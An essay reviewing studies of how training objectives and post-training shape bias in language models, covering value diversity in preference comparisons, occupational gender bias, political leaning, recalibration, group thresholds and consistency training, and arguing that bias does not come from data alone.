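Recruiting more varied raters cannot help much if they choose between nearly identical answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that the researchers wrote or selected to express different values, such as religious or secular advice on coping with a loss. Opinions varied widely within every country.

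The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose answers in English were almost all secular and focused on self-expression. Those answers covered the preferences of only 41 percent of the people surveyed. When a model generated four separate answers to a prompt, an average of 15 percent of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. A rater who wanted such an answer usually could not have chosen one, like a survey respondent whose opinion isn't among the options.

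Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn a particular set of values from different kinds of comparison. Four training methods mostly failed when models had generated the answers independently, even when the answers came from 21 different models. In head-to-head tests, the fine-tuned models did little better than chance against the originals. When one model instead wrote four answers together, instructed to make them "represent diverse values", the fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

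A language model replaced human raters in this part of the study and always picked the answer closest to the chosen value. This gave the training methods a clearer signal than real people would, yet most of them still failed when the answers were too similar. The experiment does not show that varied answers are enough to make a model serve a divided public well, because the reward model would still have to combine conflicting choices into one score. The team later collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people who chose between deliberately varied answers.

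### Bias before and after post-training

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, measured how post-training changed the behaviour of a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. They asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without giving the worker's gender. Compared with the model before post-training, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable answers. If half of the characters were female at first, these increases would raise the share to 70, 73 and 76 percent.

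The example answers contained only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, and they linked most of the 15 occupations mainly with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that this surplus is too small to explain the shift. Post-training raised the share of women across occupations but didn't change which ones the model linked most strongly with women, so the occupational stereotypes remained.

The study does not show that the objective caused the change. The original model could not follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a story to complete, while they gave the later versions a direct request. Some of the shift may come from this difference in prompts. The researchers also counted gendered words only in the example answers, not in the preference data.

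Post-training can affect one measure of bias differently from another. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), Weeber, Hinz and colleagues asked people and models to rate fictional people with randomly varied traits. One task involved a landlord deciding whether to invite an applicant to view a property. The researchers also gave the models BBQ, a test that includes questions the text doesn't answer, such as which of two people did something wrong. The table compares models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests. Ratings are on a five-point scale, and a higher BBQ score means the model chose more stereotyped answers.

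| Model | Rating of trans women compared with men, before | After | BBQ score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.17 | 0.15 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama 8B | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Llama 70B | −0.18 | 0.05 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.06 | 0.00 | 12.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.04 | 0.00 | 10.9 | 3.7 |

Human participants rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men, while none of the tuned models rated them noticeably lower. But all five tuned models chose stereotyped answers on BBQ. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models learn to respond favourably when a prompt names a marginalised group, while other associations persist, though they did not test this directly. The rise in two of the BBQ scores may be misleading, because the untuned models often failed to give a valid answer, and random guessing produces a score near zero.

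The political evidence is mixed too. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found almost no overall political leaning in untuned models from three families, and a clear leftward shift in all three after tuning. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed a model's position on some. A model with an overall score near zero may still lean left or right on individual issues. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American voters and politicians and found that apparently moderate models often combined strongly liberal positions on some topics with strongly conservative ones on others.

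### Remedies that leave the data mix alone

If an objective or a decoding rule causes a bias, developers may be able to correct it without collecting new records. If the model predicts risk, for example, they can recalibrate it after training. Suppose the model predicts a 10 percent risk of death for some patients in one group, but 15 percent of them die. Recalibration changes the prediction to 15 percent. In the study of intensive-care records from 12 hospitals, Tan and colleagues found that combining recalibration with extra records improved results for racial groups more than either did alone.

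Recalibration corrects the level of the predictions but does not help a model distinguish between patients it already confuses. Recalibration also needs true outcomes from each group. If medical records miss 40 percent of the cases in a group, it will fit the model to that undercount.

Developers can also set a different threshold for each group. If 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of another score above 600, lowering the second group's threshold can raise its acceptance rate to 50 percent. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which group thresholds equalised acceptance rates even though some of one group's labels were wrong. But equal rates do not guarantee that the right members of each group pass, and when base rates differ, some other fairness test will usually fail. This method also requires decision-makers to know each person's group and treat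 people differently because of it. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests.

Chatbots need other methods because an essay on gun control has no correct risk score. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to treat matched political topics alike. For example, they would ask it to criticise socialism and then capitalism. One measure, sentiment consistency, compares the tone and framing of the two answers. The other, helpfulness consistency, rates how directly and fully the model answers each prompt.

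Each measure is easy to satisfy alone. A model that hedges on every topic is consistent but unhelpful, and one that enthusiastically argues whatever the user asks can be helpful but one-sided every time. Phan and colleagues therefore trained on both measures. For the prompts about tone, they multiplied a score for balance by a score for helpfulness, so a useless answer scored zero however balanced it was.

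| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

This took only about 500 prompts for each measure. The improvement also carried over to a different kind of test, in which the model chose between outcomes affecting the lives of different groups. Before training, its choices implied a much lower value for the lives of every non-white racial group than for those of white people, and afterwards the implied values were much closer to equal.

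The results are strong evidence that changing the training objective can alter a model's political behaviour without rebalancing the pretraining corpus. They do not show that the model became neutral. Other language models judged its answers, and no survey or official count exists to check those judgments against. The researchers also had to decide which topics were counterparts. Treating counterpart topics alike is a reasonable standard for tone, but it could mislead if the evidence is much stronger on one side.

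### Objectives that act through data

A defender of premise 6 could object that most of these objectives also work through data. Raters' comparisons are data, and so are the prompts that Phan and colleagues used. The successful experiment by Zhang and colleagues kept the training methods the same and changed the answers offered. Ceron and colleagues found that models' political positions already matched their training text before post-training, and that the example answers used in post-training leaned even further left. Some of the bias that appears after post-training may therefore come from what the new examples contain.

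This objection is partly right, and it makes a sharp division between biased data and biased objectives hard to defend. Gadhia and colleagues ruled out only one simple data-based explanation, the number of female words. Other features of the example answers could have caused the shift. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that researchers still have no theory that predicts which changes to the training data would produce a desired behaviour.

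But the premise still fails despite this objection, because the same data can produce different behaviour under different objectives. Worst-group training, for example, changes which groups a model serves well without changing the data. Developers can sometimes adjust the data to compensate for the way a model produces its answers, but only by making the data less representative. A developer who wants a 60–40 split in the output at a temperature of 0.5 needs the model to learn a split of about 55–45, since 0.55² ÷ (0.55² + 0.45²) is about 60 percent. If the model always gives the most likely answer, it will give the same answer every time to a given prompt, and no mix of training data can produce a 60–40 split.
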